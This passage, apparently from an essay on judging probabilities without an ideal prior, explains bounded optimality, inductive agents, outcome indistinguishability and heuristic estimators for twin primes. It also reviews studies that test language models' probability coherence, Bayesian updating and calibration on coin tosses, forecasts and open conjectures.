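Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions. Let M be a machine and L_M the set of programs it can run. Take a class of environments, and give each environment E in it a probability p(E). V(l, M, E) is the value of what happens when M runs program l in environment E. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

l_opt = the l in L_M that maximizes Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E),

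where the sum runs over every environment in the class. In other words, no other program that this machine can run has a higher expected value in these environments.

A chess program that searched for the perfect move might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs (2^67,108,864), so at least one has the highest expected score under tournament rules. Although no computer can be logically omniscient, any computer of this kind can therefore meet the standard of running the best program it can hold.

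In Russell and Subramanian's main example, a mail sorter has to read the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading addresses, and the slower ones are more accurate. The second-to-last column of the table gives the expected value of each procedure if the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, and the last column gives it if the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds.

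| Procedure | Running time | Value of its answer | Next letter at 8 seconds | Next letter at random, 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| B | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

C is best with a fixed deadline of 8 seconds. When letters arrive at random times, C finishes only 30% of the time, so B is better even though its answers are worse. If the machine spent 2 seconds on each letter deciding which procedure to run, B would finish after 7 seconds and its value would fall to 0.15, so it is better to build the choice into the program. The best program can also run several procedures in a row, so that it has a rough answer if time runs out. In simulations with about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single procedure on the same hardware.

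We can treat the two prime testers as programs too. If the environments are random numbers near 10^100 and we measure value by the Brier score, the tester who reports 0.0002 is the better program, and it doesn't matter that neither is coherent.

The class of environments has to be large, however. If it contains only one question, such as whether the quadrillionth digit of pi is a 7, the best program is a few bytes long and just prints the correct answer. Nobody knows which program that is, and like the lucky guesser, it doesn't do any reasoning. To exclude such programs, the class must contain more questions than the machine can store answers to. An 8-megabyte machine can store about 20 million decimal digits, so it couldn't answer a quiz on the first billion digits of pi from a stored list alone.

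### The cost of finding the program

Somebody still has to find the best program, and the effort of finding it may outweigh its benefits. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer observe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that bounded optimality moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, and that designing boundedly optimal agents is hard in general.

This is no objection if we only want to evaluate programs, because a program can be the best one for its machine even if nobody has proved it or searched for it. As advice to designers, the standard is more useful than Good's, because they only have to search once and the program may then sort millions of letters. They can also settle for an approximation. Russell and Subramanian show how to learn the procedures from experience. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and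 its estimated quality is within 0.01 of its true quality, the finished program falls short of the best by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04.

They also define a weaker standard that ignores constant differences in speed. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal, in the average-case version, if there is a number k such that, for every program l′,

V(l, kM) ≥ V(l′, M),

where kM is a machine k times as fast as M, and V is the expected value over the class of environments. In the worst-case version, l on the faster machine must do at least as well as any rival on M in the hardest environment of each size, beyond some minimum size.

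This makes good programs easier to find. Suppose we have the best program for a deadline of 1 second, the best for 2 seconds, the best for 4, and so on. If we don't know the actual deadline, t, we can run them one after another. The first program designed for a deadline of at least t takes less than 2t, and all the programs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total. So a machine four times as fast finishes that program before the deadline, whatever the deadline is.

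The definition puts no limit on k, so a program could qualify even if it needed a machine a billion times as fast. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that meets the definition unless k were enormous. Defenders of the universal prior have a similar problem with the constant factor by which priors based on different machines can differ.

None of this helps the student, who has to bet on a single digit and has no designer to choose a program for her. There may be a best program for someone with her brain and one afternoon to work, but finding it could be harder than working out the digit.

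### Weights on environments

The probabilities p(E) look like a prior, so they seem to reintroduce the ideal prior. This matters because Leike and Hutter showed that suitable weights can give any computable way of acting a nearly perfect score.

For the mail sorter, a good reply is that the weights describe how often each kind of letter arrives where the machine will work. The post office can measure that, so nobody has to derive the weights from the contents of propositions. But this reply depends on accurate records, and there are none for a machine that has to work somewhere new.

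We could instead drop the weights and use the worst-case version, but that still needs a class of environments, and including every computable environment doesn't seem to work. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak sense in which an agent might eventually act as well as possible in any environment. It proves that no agent satisfies the strong version. For some ways of valuing future rewards, there are agents that satisfy the weak version, but the ones the paper proves exist are not computable.

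Which prime tester does better also depends on the class of questions. If they receive only the rare composites that pass all ten rounds, the tester with a credence of 0.0002 gets a Brier score of almost 1, and the tester with 0.4 gets 0.36. Bounded optimality therefore gives a definite answer only relative to a source of questions. That seems right to me for a machine with a known job, but bounded optimality can't determine the correct credence in a single conjecture.

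### Learning which advice to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues take a different approach, in which the agent learns from a long series of choices. In each round, it chooses one of several options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which might be all the programs that run within some time limit. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

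1. It does not overestimate. Its estimates, averaged over all rounds so far, must not stay above its average reward by any fixed amount in the long run.
2. It covers every hypothesis on its list. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the total reward must have fallen short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

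The first condition alone is weak, since an agent can satisfy it by always estimating 0. The second stops the agent from ignoring good advice. Together they deal with choices that depend on mathematics the agent can't work out.

In one example, an agent chooses between a fixed payment and the value of a remote binary digit of pi. If the digit is the 10^100th and the payment is 0.6, standard decision theory implies only that the agent should calculate the digit and take it if it is a 1. Most people would take the 0.6. To derive this choice, Oesterheld and colleagues consider a series of rounds in which the agent chooses in round t between the 2^t-th digit and a payment x that can change from round to round.

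One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. The payment is exactly x, so tests of this hypothesis never show a shortfall, and the agent's estimate can be below x in only finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis yield 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at or above 0.49. The same argument works for any promise below 1/2. In the long run the agent must therefore estimate at least x or 1/2, whichever is higher. Because it may not overestimate, it must also earn that much. This requires taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and the payment when x is above 1/2, except in a vanishing fraction of rounds.

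The argument assumes that remote digits are unpredictable for an agent with limited time. They look that way, but nobody has proved it.

More generally, if some option has a guaranteed payoff that the agent could identify efficiently, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least as high as the average guarantee. The agent therefore avoids sure losses in the long run. If an option's payoffs have a known average and no efficient rule can pick out rounds in which they are higher or lower, the agent earns at least that average.

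A program can meet both conditions by auctioning off each decision. Every hypothesis has an account and can't bid more than the account contains. The highest bidder's recommendation becomes the agent's choice, and its promise becomes the agent's estimate. The program then subtracts the promise from that account and adds the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of money. The program also pays every hypothesis a small allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) to hypothesis i in round t. Each hypothesis gets an unlimited total over time, so it can always be tested again, but the total paid out in a single round shrinks towards 0.

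The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses on its list. If it ran within the same time limit, a hypothesis within that limit could run the agent, recommend an option the agent doesn't choose, and promise slightly more than the agent's estimate. The agent would never test this hypothesis, so it would violate the second condition. Putnam used a similar construction against computable predictors.

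Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a choice in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same situation, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that always takes the more valuable option knows what its own program will do. If it will take the first option, the second is worth 1, so it takes the second. If it will take the second, the second is worth 0, so it takes the first. Such an agent therefore cannot exist. A boundedly rational inductive agent can face this choice and learns to take the first option almost every time, because the hypothesis that recommends that option and predicts a payoff of 1/2 is always right.

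These guarantees hold only in the long run and only relative to the list of hypotheses, so the agent may make absurd choices for the first million rounds. Logical inductors, which partly inspired the theory, have a similar weakness. They assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, and revise them over time, so that no efficient bettor can exploit them without limit. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify the odds at which someone should bet with a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture.

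### Forecasts that limited tests can't refute

When a forecaster can't know the truth, computer scientists can also judge the forecasts by whether someone with limited computing power could tell them from the truth. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea from cryptography, where a good cipher produces text that no efficient program can distinguish from random letters.

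A test receives a case and an outcome. Sometimes the outcome is the real one, and sometimes a computer has drawn it at random using the forecaster's probability for that case. The test answers yes or no. A forecaster passes if, for every test d in some chosen collection,

|P(d says yes to a real outcome) − P(d says yes to a simulated one)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) sets out this basic version and notes that there are many extensions.

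Suppose the cases are random whole numbers near 10^100, the outcome is "prime" or "composite", and ε is 0.001. A forecaster who gives every number a 1/230 chance of being prime fails a very easy test, which outputs yes if the number is even and the outcome is "prime". The test never outputs yes on real outcomes, but on simulated outcomes it does so with probability 1/2 × 1/230, or about 0.0022. She can pass this test by giving even numbers a 0 chance of being prime and odd numbers a 1/115 chance.

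Her new forecasts fail if the collection also includes a test that runs ten rounds of Miller-Rabin and returns yes when the number fails a round but the outcome is "prime". This never happens with real outcomes, but happens about 0.4% of the time with simulated ones. If she runs the ten rounds herself and gives 0.9998 to numbers that pass and 0 to the rest, she passes every possible test at this tolerance, because her forecasts are so rarely far from the truth.

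A forecaster who gives each possible value of a remote digit of pi a probability of 1/10 passes every known fast test, although the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. This is a reason to call 1/10 a good credence for someone with the student's resources.

Whether a forecaster meets the standard depends on what information the tests use. A forecaster might use a secret rule, unrelated to pi, to give 7 a probability of 1/5 at half of the positions and 0 at the other half. A test that uses only the position and the digit, and can't reproduce the rule, can't tell the real digits from ones simulated using the forecasts, because 7 comes up a tenth of the time in both. But a test that also uses the forecast can check for 7s at positions where the forecast for 7 was 0. With real digits this happens 5% of the time, and with simulated ones it never does. Dwork and colleagues therefore define a hierarchy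 of standards, which become stricter as the tests get more access to the forecaster. They show how to construct forecasters that meet the standard at every level, and prove that meeting the strictest ones can require a lot of computation.

This standard requires a source of cases and a collection of tests, but no prior over theories. It concerns averages over many cases, so a forecaster can pass and still be badly wrong about a particular number, as long as such errors are rare.

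### Twin primes below one million

Number theorists often want to estimate a single quantity without similar cases to learn from. They can usually do so by assuming that two conditions are independent unless they know of a connection. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls this the presumption of independence. One of its examples, which follows a 2012 presentation by the mathematician Terence Tao, is estimating the number of twin primes up to some limit.

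A number near x has about a 1/ln x chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with a probability of about 1/(ln x)². Applying the probability at x = 1,000,000 to all the numbers up to a million gives about 5,240 pairs. That is too low even assuming independence, because smaller numbers are more likely to be prime. Adding up 1/(ln x)² for every x from 2 to a million gives about 6,250.

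But the two conditions are connected. If x is odd, so is x + 2. Two independent numbers would both be odd with probability 1/4, whereas x and x + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, so we should double the estimate. The prime 3 lowers the estimate. Two independent numbers would both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9. For x and x + 2, the probability is only 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. We therefore multiply by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any larger prime p, the factor is p(p − 2)/(p − 1)².

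| Information used | Factor | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| Density of primes only | | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,500 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,780 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 8,540 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.966 | 8,250 |

The actual count is 8,169, so the final estimate is about 1% too high. If each pair had appeared by chance with these probabilities, a typical error would be about 90 pairs, the square root of 8,250, so an error of about 80 is unremarkable.

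We got this number without counting any twin primes. Unlike checking cases of Goldbach's conjecture, the argument gives a reason to expect roughly this many pairs. It could still be wrong. The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, yet the presumption of independence gives about 6,250 such pairs and suggests that there are infinitely many. Christiano and colleagues distinguish this kind of mistake from bad luck. The error of 90 pairs allows for chance but not for a connection that nobody has noticed.

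### What the estimate could be correct about

An all-knowing reasoner would say 8,169. But 6,250 seems to be the right answer for someone who knows only the density of primes, and 8,250 for someone who has also thought about divisibility. To make sense of this, Christiano and colleagues propose looking for a "heuristic estimator", an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It should return about 6,250 when given the density argument, and about 8,250 when given the divisibility arguments as well.

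Such a program would be something like a measure of support for bounded agents. Given a quantity and a set of arguments, it would return a definite number, whatever anyone believes. That number would depend only on the arguments supplied, not on everything the axioms entail. An estimate would then be correct on the information used if the program returned it for those arguments.

This definition depends on which estimator is the right one. Christiano and colleagues list properties that a good estimator should have. Its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms. It should accept proofs, so if it is given a proof that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate should not be negative. Repeating or rearranging arguments, or adding irrelevant ones, should not change its estimates. When no argument connects two quantities, its estimate for their product should be the product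 of its estimates for each.

They don't require each new argument to improve the estimate. The factor for divisibility by 2 is valid, but on its own it moves the estimate from 6,250 to 12,500, much further from the true count of 8,169, so a malicious teacher could mislead the estimator by stopping there. They therefore add a requirement of stability. A convincing informal argument should have some formal version that, once the estimator has it, no further set of arguments changes the estimate much. The full divisibility argument for twin primes should have this property, since anything that greatly changed the estimate would be a major discovery in number theory.

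It's easy to find programs that fail. One returns the midpoint of the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything else about them. The program then gives 1/2 to each of the four combinations, although exactly one of them occurs and the estimates should add up to 1. Another program treats the inputs of every step in a calculation as independent. For a small circuit with three input bits, it estimates that 30/64 of the inputs produce a 1, when the correct proportion is 2/8, because two of the steps share an input. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all the properties on their list. If several such estimators exist and disagree, a quantity and a set of arguments won't determine a single number either.

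No one has proved that the twin-prime estimate stays accurate for larger limits, either. The Hardy-Littlewood conjecture implies that the ratio of the estimate to the true count approaches 1, but mathematicians can't yet prove even that there are infinitely many twin primes. To prove that, they would have to lower the bound of 70 million in Zhang's theorem to 2. They have already lowered it greatly. According to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), the bound stood at 246 from 2014 until the summer of 2026, when Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. Researchers at Axiom Math used her ideas to reach 212 within three days, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 186.

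The estimate has some indirect support. Quanta Magazine's *Big Question About Primes Proved in Small Number Systems* (2019) reports that Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman proved a version of the conjecture in finite number systems and showed exactly how often twin primes appear there.

### Comparing estimates with random sampling

Later work has looked for further requirements and for simpler problems. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), examines how the requirements about sums and proofs apply to circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, if its estimates for some kind of quantity were always 30% too low, and it could work this out from the arguments it already had, it should have given higher estimates.

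The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit behind the 2022 proposal, has since turned to a more measurable goal. Its *Competing with sampling* describes the center's aim in 2025 as understanding the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling does, and introduces a "matching sampling principle". *Low probability estimation*, a talk on related work, explains this principle as the conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that works from the structure of the problem can estimate it at least as well.

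Twin primes are an example of such a comparison. If we picked 10,000 random numbers below a million and checked each one, we would expect about 82 of them to begin a twin-prime pair, give or take 9, so our estimate of the total would typically be off by about 900. The divisibility argument is off by about 80 and takes much less work. Arguments like this have a greater advantage over sampling when events are rare. We would need about 2^256 samples to tell whether something happens with probability 2^-256 or 2^-512, but for many circuits an argument from their structure can distinguish the two far more quickly.

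This kind of comparison measures an estimator's accuracy for a given amount of computation, so nobody has to agree first on the correct estimate. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reported a method that needs substantially less computation than sampling. The method applies to wide, untrained neural networks of a simple type, whose connections still have their random starting values.

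## Testing an AI system's probabilities without the ideal prior

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for almost any claim. Nobody can look up the probability an ideal prior would give, so these models also need tests that don't rely on one. A tester can compare a model's answers with one another, with an exact calculation in a small case, or with the facts once they are known.

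### Answers that have to fit together

An early test of language models' coherence came from Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models, all long since superseded, about 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England in 2025. They also asked about combinations of the two events in each pair. For any A and B, coherence requires that

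P(A) + P(B and not-A) − P(A or B) = 0.

None of the four models was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer. Sums with more positive than negative terms tended to exceed 0, as they do when people answer such questions.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest an explanation that psychologists had already proposed for people. A reasoner imagines some cases, counts those in which the event happens, and pulls the resulting proportion towards 1/2, as if there had been a few extra cases on each side. Suppose that, of ten imagined days, three have A and two have B but not A, so five have A or B. With one extra case on each side, the probabilities are 4/12, 3/12 and 6/12. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 1/12 too high. Each probability follows Carnap's formula with λ = 2. They conflict because of the partition problem, since the reasoner applies the formula to each event separately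 and divides the possibilities into two kinds in a different way each time.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to language models' forecasts of real events. One check requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires P(A) × P(B | A) to equal P(A and B). The model answers each question separately, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another.

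To put all ten checks on one scale, they calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model in an imaginary market. If a claim is true, the market pays the trader ln(p′/p) dollars for moving its price from p to p′. If the claim is false, it pays ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)). Suppose a model gives a claim 0.5 and its negation 0.6. A trader who moves these prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 gains about one cent whether or not the claim is true. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off from 1 by 0.1, but the guaranteed profit is then nearly six cents, because the payment formula gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. A model failed a check if the guaranteed profit was one cent or more.

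Paleka and colleagues tested eight models on questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of the market pairs and 52% of the news pairs.

Less consistent models also tended to be less accurate. For the check on P(A and B), the correlation between the trader's gain and the Brier score was 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions. Correlations across so few models are weak evidence, and the pattern exists partly because better models do better at both tasks.

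The researchers then tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by replacing them with the trader's prices. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. This result is compatible with the proof that the shortest move to coherence always improves the Brier score, because the proof concerns the total score for a claim and its negation. Moving their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.55 improves the total by 0.005 whether the claim is true or false. The score for the claim alone gets worse by about 0.05 if the claim is true, and better by about 0.05 if it is false.

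Some checks are also easy to pass. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten, including the negation check, but fails the check on P(A and B) because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This helps explain why the P(A and B) check is a better indicator of accuracy than the negation check.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models on invented cases. In one kind of case, the model sees a news source's past record and one of its reports, and estimates how likely the reported claim is to be true. In separate conversations, it estimates how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful and if it is careless. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that the source is careful, 0.9 that the claim is true if the source is careful, and 0.5 that it is true if the source is careless. Its probability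 for the claim should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If its direct answer is 0.80, the gap is 0.34 in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the scale Potash uses.

The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had the largest average gap, 0.37. Potash reworded some questions to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's gaps mostly appeared under only some wordings, so averaging several answers would shrink them, while many of Gemini's remained under every wording.

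If a model's direct answer differs by 0.34 from the answer calculated from its other probabilities, we know that at least one of them is wrong by 0.17 or more, even without knowing the right answer. We can't tell from the gap which one to trust. Where the gaps were large, Gemini's direct answers were worse on average than the calculated ones, while Haiku's were better.

An answer with a small gap can still be wrong. Potash generated the cases from known probabilities and so could also measure the models' errors. Even where GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was at most 0.1, its direct answers were off by 0.25 on average, or about six percentage points for a probability near 1/2. Some of this error may come from the case descriptions, many of which used words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

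### Small cases with an exact answer

If a model has to predict the next in a series of coin tosses, we can calculate what a Bayesian with a given prior would predict. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that works for many priors. A Bayesian who thinks that the order of the tosses doesn't matter can't expect imagined tosses to change her forecast on average, which statisticians call the martingale property. Suppose she uses Carnap's formula with λ = 2 and has seen three heads in four tosses, so heads has a probability of 4/6, or 2/3. If she imagines that the next toss is a head, the probability of heads on the toss after it rises to 5/7. If she imagines a tail, it falls to 4/7. The average, 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, is still 2/3.

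Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models the results of 50 coin tosses and had them generate more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian over 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but more models fell outside it over 100. Most models also failed a test with normally distributed numbers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed one with invented medical records. The researchers concluded that the way these models learn from examples in a prompt isn't Bayesian.

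The failures over 100 tosses are weaker evidence than they look because, as the researchers acknowledge, small lapses add up. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each toss has a 63% chance of at least one lapse in 100 tosses. The failures on short runs are harder to explain this way.

We can infer little about a model's prior from its passing the test. After 50 tosses, the expected range was almost the same for a Bayesian who started with a probability of 1/2 for heads as for one who started with 1/12.

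*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) directly examined the priors of small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Before seeing any tosses, every model favoured heads. Versions not trained to follow instructions generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different figure. After seeing a series of tosses, the models updated their forecasts roughly as a Bayesian would, except that they gave older tosses less weight.

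Gupta and colleagues described this by multiplying the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ at each new toss. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across models. Even with γ = 0.91, the total weight of the evidence levels off at 1/(1 − 0.91), or about 11 tosses, however many the model is given.

Discounting old tosses would be a serious mistake with an ordinary coin, but it makes sense if the coin can change. In this test, the chance of heads fell from 75% for the first 50 tosses to 25% for the next 50. Whether the discount is a fault depends on the prior probability of such a change.

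*BayesBench* (2026) compared models' predictions over 100 tosses with Carnap's formula for λ = 2. Smaller models' predictions were often closer to 1/2 than the formula's, while larger models' were frequently closer to 0 or 1. Staying closer to 1/2 is a fault only if λ = 2 is right. Someone who expects most coins to be nearly fair might use λ = 20, and after eight heads in ten tosses she would give heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss, instead of the 0.75 that λ = 2 gives.

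A probability above 0.75 is harder to defend, because no value of λ gives one after 75 heads in 100 tosses. However, the benchmark asked the models to predict the next toss and treated the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's estimate for heads. Heads is always the best single guess for this coin, so a model could estimate 0.75 and still answer "heads" with a probability near 1.

### Networks trained on random programs

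In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks from scratch to approximate the universal prior. They ran random programs and trained each network to predict the next symbol of the output. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss on such data is a mixture of all the programs, weighted by how likely each one is to be sampled. A perfect learner would therefore end up with a version of the universal prior. To make the data computable, they stopped each program after 1,000 steps.

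They also used a simpler family of sequences, in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. An exact Bayesian answer exists for this family. The largest networks of two designs matched or nearly matched it on sequences of 256 symbols, the length they had trained on. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, transformers, the design most language models use, did badly.

Nobody can calculate the exact answer for the random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues derived a bound from the programs behind the sequences, and the networks beat it. But the bound was loose, so this doesn't show how close the networks came to the universal prior. The researchers write that they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal.

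*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proves that a network can be extremely close to the ideal on average and still be far from it in particular cases. Suppose a network predicts bits exactly as the ideal mixture does, with one exception. After a certain opening, to which the mixture gives a probability of one in a billion, the network gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities for the next million bits. This raises its expected log loss by at most 10^-9 × 10^6 = 0.001 bits, and a test on sequences drawn from the mixture would almost certainly miss it. But in an environment that always starts with this opening, the network does no better than chance on the next million bits, while the ideal mixture might soon predict them almost perfectly.

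More generally, suppose the network's total log loss exceeds the ideal by η bits on average. Its extra error in an environment with prior weight w can be on the order of η/w. Under the universal prior, each additional bit in an environment's shortest program halves w and so doubles the possible error. However, the average extra error, with environments weighted by w, is only on the order of η.

Li and Teng also give a bound for cases where environments come up at different rates in use than in training. If no environment comes up more than C times as often in use as in training, the error is at most of the order of log C + Cη. With η = 0.001, the second term is 0.01 when C = 10 and a million when C = 10^9.

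So good results in these small settings don't show that a model agrees with an ideal prior on open questions. An open conjecture can't appear in the training data with its correct answer, and similar questions may be rare there. A network is also a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) credits Sterkenburg with the stronger finding that no computable approximation can have any of the universal prior's optimality properties.

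Even a network with no error would only match the prior used to generate its training data. That prior depends on the seven-instruction programming language that Grau-Moya and colleagues chose, just as the universal prior depends on the choice of machine.

### Mathematical claims that someone later settles

A proof can show how good a model's probabilities were without any argument about priors. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. The model could list only conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or refuting, and it stated a probability for each. It gave the list and probabilities on 12 August 2026, then worked on all the conjectures until 1 September.

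After removing problems that already had solutions and problems with faulty statements, the researchers had 87 left. The model's probabilities for these averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 successes, but it solved only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. The probabilities did help to rank the problems, since the model solved four of the 17 to which it had given at least 0.75 and five of the other 70.

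The rule about 50% made a good score impossible. With 78 failures, even the best possible probabilities of 0.5 or higher would have scored about 0.22. The model's main mistake was listing those 78 problems. There were also only nine successes, and they weren't independent, since some of the problems had similar solutions.

Establishing what the model had solved took a lot of work. Five problems described as open on its list had already been solved, and two of its answers relied on conditions missing from the problem statements. Khaitan and colleagues checked the solutions in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. Lean verifies only the formal statement it receives, so one AI model translated each formal statement back into English and another compared the translation with the original conjecture. A few of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.

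These probabilities concern the model's chances of success, not the truth of the conjectures. A mathematician can be 99% sure that Goldbach's conjecture is true and still think she has almost no chance of proving it. To test credences in the conjectures, we would have to ask how likely each one is to be true and wait for proofs and counterexamples.

However, the conjectures that mathematicians settle first may not be typical. Suppose a model gives each of 100 conjectures a probability of 0.8, and 80 of them are true. Mathematicians first prove ten and find counterexamples to ten others. Only half of the settled conjectures are true, so the model looks overconfident. Its Brier score is 0.34 on the settled conjectures, although it would be 0.16 on all 100.

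We can avoid this problem with questions that a computer can settle whenever we like. Near 10^100, about one in 61 of the numbers that aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 is prime. As a simple test of outcome indistinguishability, we could give a model 10,000 of these numbers, allow it no calculator and little time, and then test them all. About 160 should be prime, give or take 13. If the model gave each number a probability of 1/230, its probabilities would add up to only 43, and we would know that it hadn't accounted for the numbers not being divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

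### A coherent system that is badly wrong

Suppose an AI system reviews software updates. Let F mean that an update has a serious fault, and T that an automatic test raises an alarm. In fact, 40% of updates are faulty, and the test raises an alarm for 80% of those and for 10% of the others. The system has the correct figures for the test, but it gives F a prior of only 0.01.

| Combination | System's probability | Actual frequency |
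|---|---|---|
| Fault and alarm | 0.008 | 0.32 |
| Fault, no alarm | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| No fault, alarm | 0.099 | 0.06 |
| No fault, no alarm | 0.891 | 0.54 |

The system calculates all its other probabilities from the middle column, so it passes all of Paleka and colleagues' checks. For example, P(T) is 0.008 + 0.099 = 0.107, and P(F | T) is 0.008/0.107, or about 0.075. Multiplying these two probabilities gives 0.008, the system's probability for a fault and an alarm together. Its answers don't depend on how we word the questions. If it also treats the updates as independent, with a fixed fault rate of 1%, imaginary data never change its forecasts, and it passes the martingale test.

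When an alarm goes off, the system correctly raises its probability of a fault, but only from 1% to 7.5%, while 84% of the updates that set off the alarm are faulty. Its probabilities for F after each test result have an average Brier score of 0.354, compared with 0.120 for someone who knew the actual frequencies. A system that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25, although it would fail three of the ten consistency checks.

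A record of outcomes would soon expose the mistake. If the fault rate were 1%, the chance of four or more faulty updates in ten would be only about two in a million. The same record might not change the system's forecasts, because the system can be coherent while treating the 1% rate as certain.

Without knowing the correct prior, we can check whether an AI system's answers contradict one another, whether they change with the wording of the question, and whether its changes in probability follow from its earlier answers. With a record of outcomes, we can also check whether its probabilities match the observed frequencies and look for signs that it has ignored evidence or easy arithmetic.

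A single open question has no such record. Suppose two coherent systems have done equally well on other mathematical claims, but one gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.6. None of these tests can show which system judged the evidence better. A proof of the conjecture would show only that the first system's probability was closer to the truth.
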